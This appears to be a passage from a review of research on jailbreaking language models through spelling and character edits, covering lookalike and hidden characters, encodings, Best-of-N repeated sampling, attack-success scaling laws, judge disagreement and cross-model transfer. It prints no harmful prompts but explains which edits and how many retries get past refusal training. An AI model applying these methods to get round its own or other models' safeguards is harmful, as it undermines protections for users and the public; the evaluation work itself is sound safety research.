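Their explanation starts with the tokenizer. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word that follows it, so a space rarely becomes a token of its own. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers they compared. After a lone space, a model may therefore predict a number, begin a numbered list and continue with the answer. With the space added, Vicuna began 82% of its answers with a number and Mistral 97%, while neither did so without it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the original Llama 7B never began with a number and its rate still rose from 1% to 92%.

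The experiment supports the view that refusal depends heavily on the first tokens of an answer. It also shows a possible source of error in tests of misspelt text. *SORRY-Bench* reports that Llama 2 and Gemma fulfilled 7 to 30 percentage points more harmful requests when the template's special markers were missing. A researcher who formats the prompt slightly wrongly could therefore mistake an effect of the template for an effect of spelling. Using the same template for clean and altered requests reduces this risk, but if the template is wrong, the rate measured for clean requests will still be wrong.

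### Hidden characters, lookalikes and rearranged letters

Few studies test several families of character-level edits on the same models. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (Sarabamoun, 2025) does so on seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. The study made more than 2,800 attempts with altered versions of only ten harmful requests. Automatic rules, including keyword matching, classified the answers, and a manual review covered the unclear cases.

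Three of its four groups mostly leave text readable: hidden or control characters, lookalike letters, and structural changes such as reordered letters and split words. The fourth, encodings, includes unreadable forms such as Base64 and ciphers, but also leetspeak, which many people can read. The table gives percentage success rates, with averages over the seven models in the last row.

| Model | Hidden and control characters | Lookalikes | Reordering and splitting | Encodings |
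|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 52 | 42 | 44 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 92 | 84 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84 | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 28 | 26 | 66 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 82 | 86 | 86 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56 | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 4 | 10 | 32 | 28 |
| Average | 55 | 56 | 65 | 66 |

Encodings, which Sarabamoun calls the most effective group, average only one point higher than reordering and splitting. Without Phi-3, reordering and splitting would average 68% and encodings 61%. The ranking also varies between models. Lookalikes had the highest rate of any group for Mistral 7B and the lowest for DeepSeek-R1 8B.

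The larger problem is that every measure in the study is a success rate on altered text, and none subtracts the rate on clean text. Much of Mistral 7B's 92% for lookalikes may have nothing to do with the edit, because a version of the same model fulfilled 67% of the clean requests in SORRY-Bench. The small set of requests adds uncertainty. Variants of one request probably tend to succeed or fail together, so 2,800 attempts on ten requests would provide much less information than attempts on 2,800 different requests.

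The study is more useful for comparing edits within one model, where the requests and the judge stay the same. For gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, hidden characters succeeded 4% of the time, while reordering and splitting succeeded 32% of the time. An evaluator who tested only hidden characters would have thought the model much safer than it was.

### Why rates from different studies can't be ranked

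Lin's 100%, Sarabamoun's 92% and Moshood's 19 confirmed cases cannot be put on one scale because the studies differ too much in their questions and in the outcomes they counted.

| Study | Harmful requests | What counts as a success | Rate on clean requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SORRY-Bench* | 440 | A trained judge finds that the answer fulfils the request | 16–68% |
| Lin and colleagues | 100 | The answer contains no refusal phrase | 0–73% |
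| Sarabamoun | 10 | Rules and some manual review find a policy violation or an overridden safeguard | Not part of the measures |
| Dhahbi and Thimmaraju | 81 | A judge model rates severity on four levels | 7–21% (weighted) |
| Moshood and colleagues | 97 | People confirm that a refusal became compliance | Below 5% |

Part of the difference in clean rates comes from the requests in each benchmark. SORRY-Bench includes categories such as legal advice, which most models give, while AdvBench mostly requests instructions for plainly harmful acts. A model can therefore score higher on SORRY-Bench without being less safe.

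The success rate also depends on the severity threshold. Across all the techniques that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried, the same answers gave a success rate of 22.6% if only full compliance counted and 52.7% on their weighted scale.

#### How far judges disagree

SORRY-Bench includes 7,040 answers that people labelled as fulfilling or refusing a request. Its researchers used 4,400 of them, half from reworded requests, to measure how well automated judges agreed with people. Their measure was Cohen's kappa,

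κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers on which judge and human agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The fine-tuned Mistral judge scored 0.81 and GPT-4o 0.79. HarmBench's classifier scored 0.53, and a search for refusal phrases only 0.37.

Lin and colleagues relied on such a search, and 74 of the 80 verdicts they checked by hand were right, which is much better than SORRY-Bench would lead one to expect. Phrase matching works well when models refuse in stock phrases, as many older ones did. It is less reliable with newer models and can overcount or undercount their refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase matching but 20.9% according to a judge, because the model often opened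 with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational style, the figures were 7.0% and 11.5%. The gap between the two models was therefore 26 points by phrase matching and 9 according to the judge.

Even when a capable judge model replaces phrase matching, the wording of its instructions affects the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers under twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

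The variation also depended on the type of request. Verdicts on copyright requests shifted by up to 39.6 points, while those on harassment didn't shift at all. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every wording, but models in the middle of the ranking often changed places. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the verdicts differ but not which wording is most accurate.

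These requests were in ordinary spelling. Li, Liu and Wu found that rates can vary by 18 points either way depending on the judge. For altered text, two studies could therefore report rates 36 points apart for identical answers if one used a strict judge and the other a lenient one. Most of the changes in the SORRY-Bench table are far smaller than that gap.

A comparison within one study is safer, but even a single judge may make more mistakes on answers to altered requests than on answers to clean ones. Human review confirmed only 6.1% of the apparent failures that Moshood and colleagues checked. To be confirmed, the altered request had to keep its harmful intent and the answer had to comply with it. The unconfirmed failures all made the edits look more effective than they were.

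The refusal rates of commercial models also include blocks by the provider's filters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* counts these blocks separately. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

### Whether the answers are as useful

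An altered request can avoid a refusal but still receive a poor answer. Lin and colleagues noticed that some of the characters they added were more likely than a space to produce gibberish, and their phrase search counted this gibberish as harmful. In Aswal and Jaiswal's study, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini nearly always stayed on topic, though its answers could still have been wrong or vague.

The maths tests by Zhuo and colleagues give a rough idea of the loss of accuracy. A model that makes arithmetic mistakes because of typos would probably also make mistakes in a long set of harmful instructions. A short offensive message may need much less precision.

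The four-level scale that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju used comes closer to measuring usefulness, but its average combines two quantities:

average score = share of answers that are not full refusals × average severity of those answers

Leetspeak could have lowered the average by causing more refusals, by making the remaining answers less detailed, or both. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to take requests that a model answers both in plain text and in leetspeak, and compare the detail and accuracy of each pair of answers. None of the five studies in the table above reports such a comparison.

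### Model size and language

Larger models could be safer on altered text because they may recognize a misspelt harmful request more reliably and refuse it, or less safe because they can understand requests that a smaller model would misread. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested how well models understand such text by adding typos to questions that each model had answered correctly. Larger models kept more of their accuracy, though they still made errors.

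Model size had no consistent effect in the refusal tests. In SORRY-Bench, misspelling raised the share of requests fulfilled by eight percentage points for Llama 3 8B and one for Llama 3 70B, but the larger model fulfilled more of the misspelt requests (36% against 30%) because it had fulfilled more of the unedited ones. In Sarabamoun's tests, the three mostly readable groups of edits succeeded on average 78% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 7B, 40% with 8B, 85% with 14B and 61% with 32B. Sarabamoun suggests that training matters more than size, which fits the low rates for gpt-oss 20B. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models differ in many ways and the rates at which they fulfil unedited requests are unknown.

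Those clean rates can vary widely even within one model family. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured unsafe answers from four sizes of Qwen3, a model whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch on or off.

| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
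| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. Turning on reasoning changed the 1.7B model's rate by about as much as misspelling changed Llama 3 8B's. Researchers who test altered text on models with different reasoning settings could easily confuse the two effects. Reasoning models also complicate judging, because a visible chain of reasoning can contain harmful details even if the final answer refuses.

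Evidence on typos in languages other than English comes mainly from tests of ability. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* simulated the typing errors people make on different keyboards and tested 18 open models on tasks such as maths, translation and question answering, none of which measures refusal.

Results in English may not carry over to Korean. Korean letters, called jamo, combine into blocks, and each block normally has a single Unicode number, so one wrong letter replaces the whole character. Someone who forgets the shift key while typing 빵 ("bread", 48757) gets 방 ("room", 48169). *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such typos lowered performance regardless of model size, even in models specialized in Korean. If larger models are no better at reading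 these typos, they may also be no better at recognizing a misspelt harmful request. Testing this would require harmful requests in Korean with and without the typos.

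## Refusal tests with many random variants

When Moshood and colleagues altered requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, human reviewers confirmed a harmful answer in only about 0.5% of cases. That is the rate for a single try, but a person with a short program can send hundreds of randomly edited versions of the same request and needs only one harmful answer. If every request had a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, 39% of requests would get at least one within 100 tries.

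### One try and many tries

A test with many variants produces two different numbers. The per-try rate is the share of all tries that succeed, while coverage is the share of requests for which at least one try succeeds. If request i has a chance pᵢ per try, averaging the earlier formula for independent tries over all requests gives

coverage after N tries = average over all requests of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

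With N = 1, coverage equals the per-try rate. With more tries, it also depends on how the successes are spread across requests.

Suppose a test finds an average success rate of 2% per try. If every request has a 2% chance, at least one of 100 tries succeeds for 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% of requests. If half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but at least one of 100 tries succeeds for only 0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) = 49% of requests. More tries would bring the first figure close to 100%, but the second cannot exceed 50%.

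Trying each request once doesn't distinguish these cases, because 200 requests would produce about four successes in either. To find out which requests almost never succeed, an evaluator has to try each one repeatedly.

### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind. For each of 159 HarmBench requests, the researchers drew new random surface edits on every try and stopped at the first harmful answer or after 10,000 tries. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers manually checked every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

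Coverage reached 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When each request was sent to Claude once, unaltered, one of 159 succeeded (0.6%). Many of the successes came early, and coverage on Claude reached 41% after 100 tries. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest coverage of the major commercial models, at 50%, with its optional safety filter switched off.

The gap between 78% and 0.6% reflects two changes, since the altered requests had both random edits and up to 10,000 tries. To separate them, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times. Also with 500 tries, edited requests succeeded for 24% to 68% of the set on three commercial models. That was 3.5 times the success rate of unaltered requests on two of the models and 22 times on the third, so repetition alone must have succeeded for roughly 3% to 19% of the set. Repetition therefore explains some of the successes,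 but far fewer than the edits do.

The edits also worked at temperature zero, though coverage after 10,000 tries fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Resampling unaltered requests at temperature zero achieved very little because the responses barely varied.

These models date from 2024. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model from April 2025. After 1,000 tries, random text edits had bypassed the model's refusals on 92.6% of the 159 requests according to one automated judge and 88.6% according to another.

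#### Whether a successful variant works again

Hughes and colleagues sent variants that had succeeded another 100 times each. Across text, images and spoken requests, the variants worked again only about 20% of the time. For text alone, the average was 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first success therefore depended partly on luck, and a variant that is unreliable on one model is a poor candidate for use on another.

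Luck can't be the whole explanation. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the Best-of-N data to estimate each request's chance of success per try. In many of the data sets they examined, even the easiest item had a chance of only about 1% or 10%. A variant that works 30% of the time is well above that, so some variants must be better than others. Hughes and colleagues looked for patterns that distinguish the successful variants but found no significant ones.

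### What random edits add to resampling

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) used far fewer tries in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, with 25 random variants of each request. They tested 17 models on an early version of SORRY-Bench with 450 requests. In the main experiment, the models always picked the most probable token, so each unaltered request had one fixed answer. Random edits raised the success rate by up to 11 to 21 percentage points for models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families.

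Changing characters throughout a request worked better than inserting a random string, in some cases about twice as well. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered edits disturb the tokens of the request, while an inserted string leaves most of them unchanged. Larger models tended to be safer than smaller ones, with exceptions such as the largest Phi 3. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits each, which lets it run on cheaper hardware, tended to make it less safe.

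When the models instead chose tokens at random, the unaltered requests also got 25 different answers. Random edits then generally lowered the success rate, although deleting characters still raised it for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. This seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found that edits worked much better than resampling.

More recent evidence suggests that random edits do help, at least with more tries. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B 100 times each. At least one try succeeded for 52 of the requests when they were unaltered, and for 89 when they had random character edits.

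Part of the disagreement may come from the way Vega and colleagues counted. They did not treat a single harmful answer as enough. A request counted as a success only if

(1/k) × Σ c(x, yⱼ) > γ

where k is the number of variants (25), c is the judge's verdict on answer yⱼ to request x (1 for harmful, 0 otherwise), and γ is a threshold. The threshold guards against judge errors, which accumulate over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will flag at least one of 25 safe answers 22% of the time, and at least one of 100 safe answers 63% of the time.

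Vega and colleagues used human labels for 1,220 samples to set a separate threshold for each kind of edit. These thresholds reduce false alarms, but they can also discard requests for which only one or two variants worked. Variety should matter most for those requests, so the thresholds may understate how much edits help someone who needs only one success. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by reading every flagged answer, which takes far more work.

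### The scaling law and the dispute over it

Hughes and colleagues found that coverage rose with the number of tries in a regular way. They fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here ASR is the coverage after N tries, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant a is the value of −log(ASR) when N is 1, and the exponent b sets how fast coverage improves. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log(ASR)) = log a − b log N, which is a straight line when plotted against log N.

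With the made-up values a = 3 and b = 0.3, coverage would be 5% after one try, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. Each hundredfold increase in tries divides −log(ASR) by about four. A curve like this approaches 100%, which implies that every request would eventually succeed, but Hughes and colleagues say that this needs testing with many more tries.

They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict coverage at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for models that ended with high coverage. Llama 3 8B's coverage rose faster than any curve of this form.

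#### Where the curve comes from

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the power law is surprising, because success on a single request should follow a different pattern. If each try succeeds with probability p, −log of the success probability after N tries is approximately (1 − p)^N. That falls exponentially, much faster than a power law such as N^(−b). They checked individual requests and found that each followed the exponential pattern.

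The improvement is slow because it is averaged over requests of very different difficulty. After 1,000 tries, a request with a 1% chance per try has almost certainly succeeded, but one with a 1 in 10,000 chance has only about a 10% chance of having succeeded. The average keeps rising slowly as these harder requests succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests whose chance per try, p, is near 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A smaller b means more requests are nearly impossible.

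This also explains the result for Llama 3 8B. Random edits eventually succeeded for all 159 requests on that model, so no nearly impossible requests slowed the average down.

Feng and colleagues turned the idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the per-try chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, this gives

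1 − ASR ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. When coverage is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this becomes the law of Hughes and colleagues with b = α.

The simplest alternative treats each request's observed success rate as exact, so a request with no successes in 100 tries is predicted never to succeed. Based on 100 tries per request on GPT-4.1 mini, this method predicted 77.2% coverage after 1,000 tries, while the Beta method predicted 89.4%. The actual figure was 92.6%. Across three kinds of attack, two models and two judges, the average error was 12.0 points for the simple method and 1.7 for the Beta method.

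#### Whether there is a fixed exponent

In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli argued that the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, 1 − ASR, does not follow a clean power law in the number of tries, N. If it fell as N^(−ν), the exponent ν would be constant. In tests with up to 10,000 tries, ν instead rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred, and showed no sign of levelling off.

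The measured exponent would drift somewhat even if Hughes and colleagues were right, because their law concerns −log(ASR), which differs from 1 − ASR when coverage is low. But under their law, it would rise to b and stay there. Its continued rise is therefore the evidence against a fixed exponent.

In Biroli's model, borrowed from the physics of glass, each request has a barrier that an attempt must cross, and each random variant raises or lowers that barrier. The chance of success per try then follows a roughly log-normal distribution across requests, with fewer nearly impossible requests than a Beta distribution would have. Using data from 100 variants per request, the model estimated the share of requests still refused after up to 10,000 variants to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta method was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one language model and almost 2 on another.

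A second disagreement concerns very large numbers of tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that the share of requests left can start to fall exponentially:

1 − ASR ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

C is a constant and μ is the strength of the exponential part. They saw the exponential part when they added text that a program had optimized against the model. Without that text, μ was zero and only the slower power law remained, so their finding does not apply to random spelling edits.

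Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the small size of the test sets. In a set of P requests, the hardest has some chance p_min of succeeding on each try. Once all the others have succeeded, the expected share left after N tries is (1 − p_min)^N / P, which falls exponentially for any model. As evidence, Biroli drew random subsets from 400 requests and found that the exponential fall began later in larger subsets.

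That is good evidence for Biroli's own data but weaker as a reply to Halder and colleagues, because the barrier model covers only variants drawn independently at random and excludes optimized text like theirs.

The barrier model has also had little testing on spelling changes. Biroli tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most runs added random noise to the token vectors. Only one control run, on one model, used character edits, though the same equations fitted it well. The main judge was also unreliable. In a human audit, only 14% of the answers it had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. When Biroli repeated the forecasts with the stricter labels, they were still more accurate than the Beta method's.

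If the exponent rises with N, a safety team that fits a power law to a small number of tries will overestimate how many requests remain safe after a large number. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models with the highest coverage, which fits this pattern.

### Coverage from stored tries

Within the number of tries that an evaluator has already made, no law is necessary. Zhang and colleagues use an exact formula. Suppose the evaluator stores M tries for each request, and k_b of them succeed for request b. The chance that N of those tries, picked at random, include at least one success is

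1 − C(M − k_b, N) / C(M, N)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The fraction is the probability that all N picks are failures. Averaging the result over all requests gives the coverage after N tries. With 100 stored tries and two successes, for example, ten tries would include a success 19% of the time.

The formula can't go beyond M, and zero successes don't prove that a request is safe. By the rule of three, a request that fails 100 times in a row could still have about a 3% chance of succeeding on each try.

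Zhang and colleagues applied it to three open models from 2024 whose only safeguard was their own refusal training. Each model received 100 random character variants of 100 HarmBench requests. The last column shows what coverage would be if every request had the same chance as the average.

| Model | Success per try | Coverage after 100 tries | Coverage if all requests were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
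| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3% | 62% | 99% |

Gemma's results resemble the second worked example. Its successes were concentrated in some requests, while 38 of the 100 never succeeded. From the per-try rates alone, a reader would expect all three models to fail almost completely against a persistent user, which overstates the problem for Gemma. Treating Gemma's 4.3% per-try rate as its overall risk would understate the problem.

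The number of tries a request needs depends partly on the request itself. Hughes and colleagues ranked their requests by this number, and the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. A benchmark with many easy requests will therefore produce high coverage on most models.

### What evaluators should report

A success rate from repeated tries means little without the number of tries allowed, because which of two attacks does better can depend on that number. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues compared random text edits with a model trained to write text that defeats refusals. The trained model did better on a single try, but random edits overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, random edits reached a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. Reporting success rates after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, for example, lets readers choose the figure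 that matches the users they worry about.

Evaluators should also show that the tries differed. Zhang and colleagues found that one condition in an early version of their experiment had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero, so the 100 answers were in effect one repeated try. They recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of tries. In their corrected experiment, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio may indicate a mistake but doesn't prove one, since a filter that blocks every try returns the same refusal each time. The number of distinct prompts is also worth reporting, particularly after normalisation, which in this study left all 100 variants of a request distinct.

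The number of successes for each request is more useful than any average. A reader can use these counts to calculate coverage for every N up to the number of stored tries, see whether the failures are concentrated, and fit whichever curve is right. The counts also identify requests with only one flagged answer, which a person should check first for judge error.

Finally, successes differ in severity. Zhang and colleagues graded harmful answers on three levels: those that only alluded to the harmful behaviour, those that described it in general terms, and those that gave specific, usable details. For a different attack in the same study, counting only the top level reduced coverage to about a third of the headline figure on two of the three models. Repeated tries make this grading more important, because someone who gets a vague answer can keep trying for a better one. Evaluators should therefore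 report how many tries it took to get both the first harmful answer and the most severe answer to each request.

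## Why the same kinds of edit work on different models

Random edits produced harmful answers from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the companies trained them separately. Researchers call this transfer, but they use the word for several findings, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

### Three meanings of transfer

If two models both answer the same altered request, that particular string may be effective on both. The kind of edit may instead be responsible, in which case another scramble of the same words would have worked as well. Or both models may be weak on that request, so that they would often answer it in any unusual form.

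| Claim | Harmless illustration | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same string works on several models | "Braed" works on every model, while "berad" works on none | Strings that worked on one model do better on another than other variants of the same request |
| The same kind of edit works on several models | Swapped letters work on every model, but the best swap differs | On each model, new variants do better than clean text with the same number of tries |
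| The same requests are weak everywhere | Every model answers the question about bread, and none answers the one about cake | Models agree on which requests are hardest |

The claim about strings is the hardest to test. For models A and B, the useful quantity is

lift = P(works on B | worked on A) − P(works on B)

where both probabilities cover variants of one request made with one kind of edit. Without that restriction, easy requests look like transfer. If every variant of an easy request has a 30% chance on each model, a variant that worked on A will work on B 30% of the time. That seems impressive next to an average of 2% over all requests, but the lift is zero.

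Chance also makes it harder to test whether a string that works on one model works on another. In the Best-of-N experiments, successful text variants worked again only about 30% of the time on the same model. Most such strings are thus unreliable even on the model where they first worked, which is evidence that they don't work reliably across many models. A single try on a second model shows little, so researchers have to send each string to both models many times.

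Testing a kind of edit requires many variants, because a single one can be misleading. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for three versions of an attack that rewrites requests. The best version succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral 7B, but for 88% of requests, at least one of the three succeeded. Testing only one typo could misrepresent typos in general in the same way.

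There is fairly good evidence that the same requests tend to get past different models' refusals. In the Best-of-N experiments, the order of requests by difficulty of jailbreaking was similar for most pairs of models. Correlations were usually 0.6 to 0.8 but fell to 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with an added internal defence, so training can change which requests get through most easily. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* suggests one cause. It tested nonsense text added to requests and found that transfer depended partly on how strongly the request alone activated the model's refusal direction. A request that barely triggers a refusal may be easy to disguise with any kind of edit.

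### What separately trained models have in common

Most chat models use subword tokenizers built from similar text. Common English words are usually whole tokens in all of them, so the same misspelling can split a word into several tokens in every model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that text attacks transfer between models because text enters through "a shared, discrete tokenizer", whereas each model converts images into vectors in its own way. An earlier version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), reports that attacks on language models' internal representations succeeded on the targeted models but failed on others.

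Different models' tokenizers are only loosely "shared". The tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 split the same misspelt Turkish word differently. Similar tokenizers can let one edit disrupt two models, but the edit may not weaken refusal in both.

Models also learn from overlapping collections of web text that contain many spelling errors, which helps explain why different models can answer an altered request at all. The ability to read broken-up text seems to develop along with general ability, so developers would not have to teach it deliberately. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, OLMo 2 7B got better at programming tasks with unusual token splits during pre-training, then improved sharply after supervised fine-tuning. Its results on normally split tasks improved at the same stages.

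A third feature the models share is refusal training on clean prose. This could explain why fragmenting safety-related words weakened refusals in all five models that Li, Liu and Wu tested. Their result is evidence that the same kind of edit works on different models, but the success rates for each model don't show whether the same edited string would work on more than one.

Models that share these features can still respond very differently to the same prompts. In Aswal and Jaiswal's study, role-play instructions brought back most of Llama 3 8B's refusals but raised Gemma 1.1 7B's harmful rate from 55% to between 85% and 98%, though many of Gemma's answers were off topic. A shared weakness in reading altered text therefore doesn't determine whether the whole prompt succeeds.

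### Similar internal representations

Models may also organize text in similar ways internally, even if their tokenizers differ. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families that ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counted as a success if at least one score reached 0.5.

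To measure similarity, the researchers gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded an activation vector for each, about 80% of the way through the network. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest vectors. The similarity of two models is

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

where G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighbour links in each model. A value of 1 means that both models group the prompts identically. The measure works for models with different tokenizers or vector lengths, because it compares only which prompts are neighbours.

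Angell and colleagues then checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the second. No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

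In a talk, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for some other cause. A listener objected that a model has almost the same representations before and after refusal training but refuses very differently. Angell replied that using harmless prompts makes the test harder to pass, so a correlation is stronger evidence. The reply is fair, but the objection still shows that similarity isn't enough for transfer.

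#### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity between models helps attacks transfer, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. They included the imitating model's own refusals in the training data to preserve its safety training. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, prompts that were strong on the imitating model had higher average success on the model it imitated than before the training.

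The increase in transfer can't have come from more similar tokenizers, because the tokenizers stayed the same. The imitated model and the fixed prompts didn't change either, so the training could only change which prompts counted as strong on the imitating model. In the talk, Angell described a role-play prompt that worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen2.5 7B. After Qwen was trained to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted the prompt, Qwen began to refuse it too. Qwen's remaining weaknesses then predicted Llama's better, because Qwen had lost one that Llama didn't share. For the fixed prompts, the training therefore made failures easier to predict but didn't create new ones in the imitated model.

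Little of this evidence concerns spelling. Removing vowels is the clearest character-level edit among the 33 strategies. Angell classed it with ciphers because it only manipulates the prompt's characters, and noted that a model might not understand the result. The conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that prompts giving the model a persona transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. If misspellings behave more like ciphers than like personas, shared representations may explain less about why they transfer than about why role-play does.

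### Identical training, different weaknesses

If shared training material determined which prompts succeed, models trained on the same material should have the same weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models with one billion parameters each. They pre-trained three models on each of 25 data sets, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order.

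The researchers sent 3,212 harmful prompts to each model 20 times and recorded how often it did not refuse. They compared models by the correlation between these rates, corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

Here r is the observed correlation and ρ is each model's reliability, estimated by comparing one half of its answers with the other. The table also shows what share of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model did so on the other. The last measure is how often the same template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models, where a template is fixed text that surrounds the request.

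| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that carried over | Same best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run, data and safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Data and safety training | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Safety training | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

The pairs in the middle row have the same tokenizer, web text and refusal examples, but the best template was the same in only about a quarter of them. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because small differences in how the hardware performs calculations accumulate during training. Much of the outcome therefore depends on chance differences in training rather than on the causes that models share.

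Changing the data as well lowered the correlation by only another 0.032, so overlapping web text does little to explain which prompts succeed, at least within this family of models. It matters more for how often they succeed, since the choice of data set accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' overall success rates.

The prompts used jailbreak templates instead of spelling edits, and much larger models may agree more. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and an audit adjusted its average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed that models from the same pre-training run agreed more closely than models from different runs.

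### Separate failures with a similar cause

These results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that models fail independently. Each developer trains a model that can read misspellings but leaves misspelled requests out of its refusal data. Every model then has a similar gap, but which strings get past its refusals depends on chance details of its own training. If this explanation is right, the same kinds of edit should work on different models, but the lift for individual strings should be close to zero. If shared representations matter, the lift should be positive and larger between similar models.

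Angell's AUROC can't distinguish between the two views because it pools all requests and strategies. It would be high even if role-play merely worked better than a cipher on both models, or if the same requests were easy on both.

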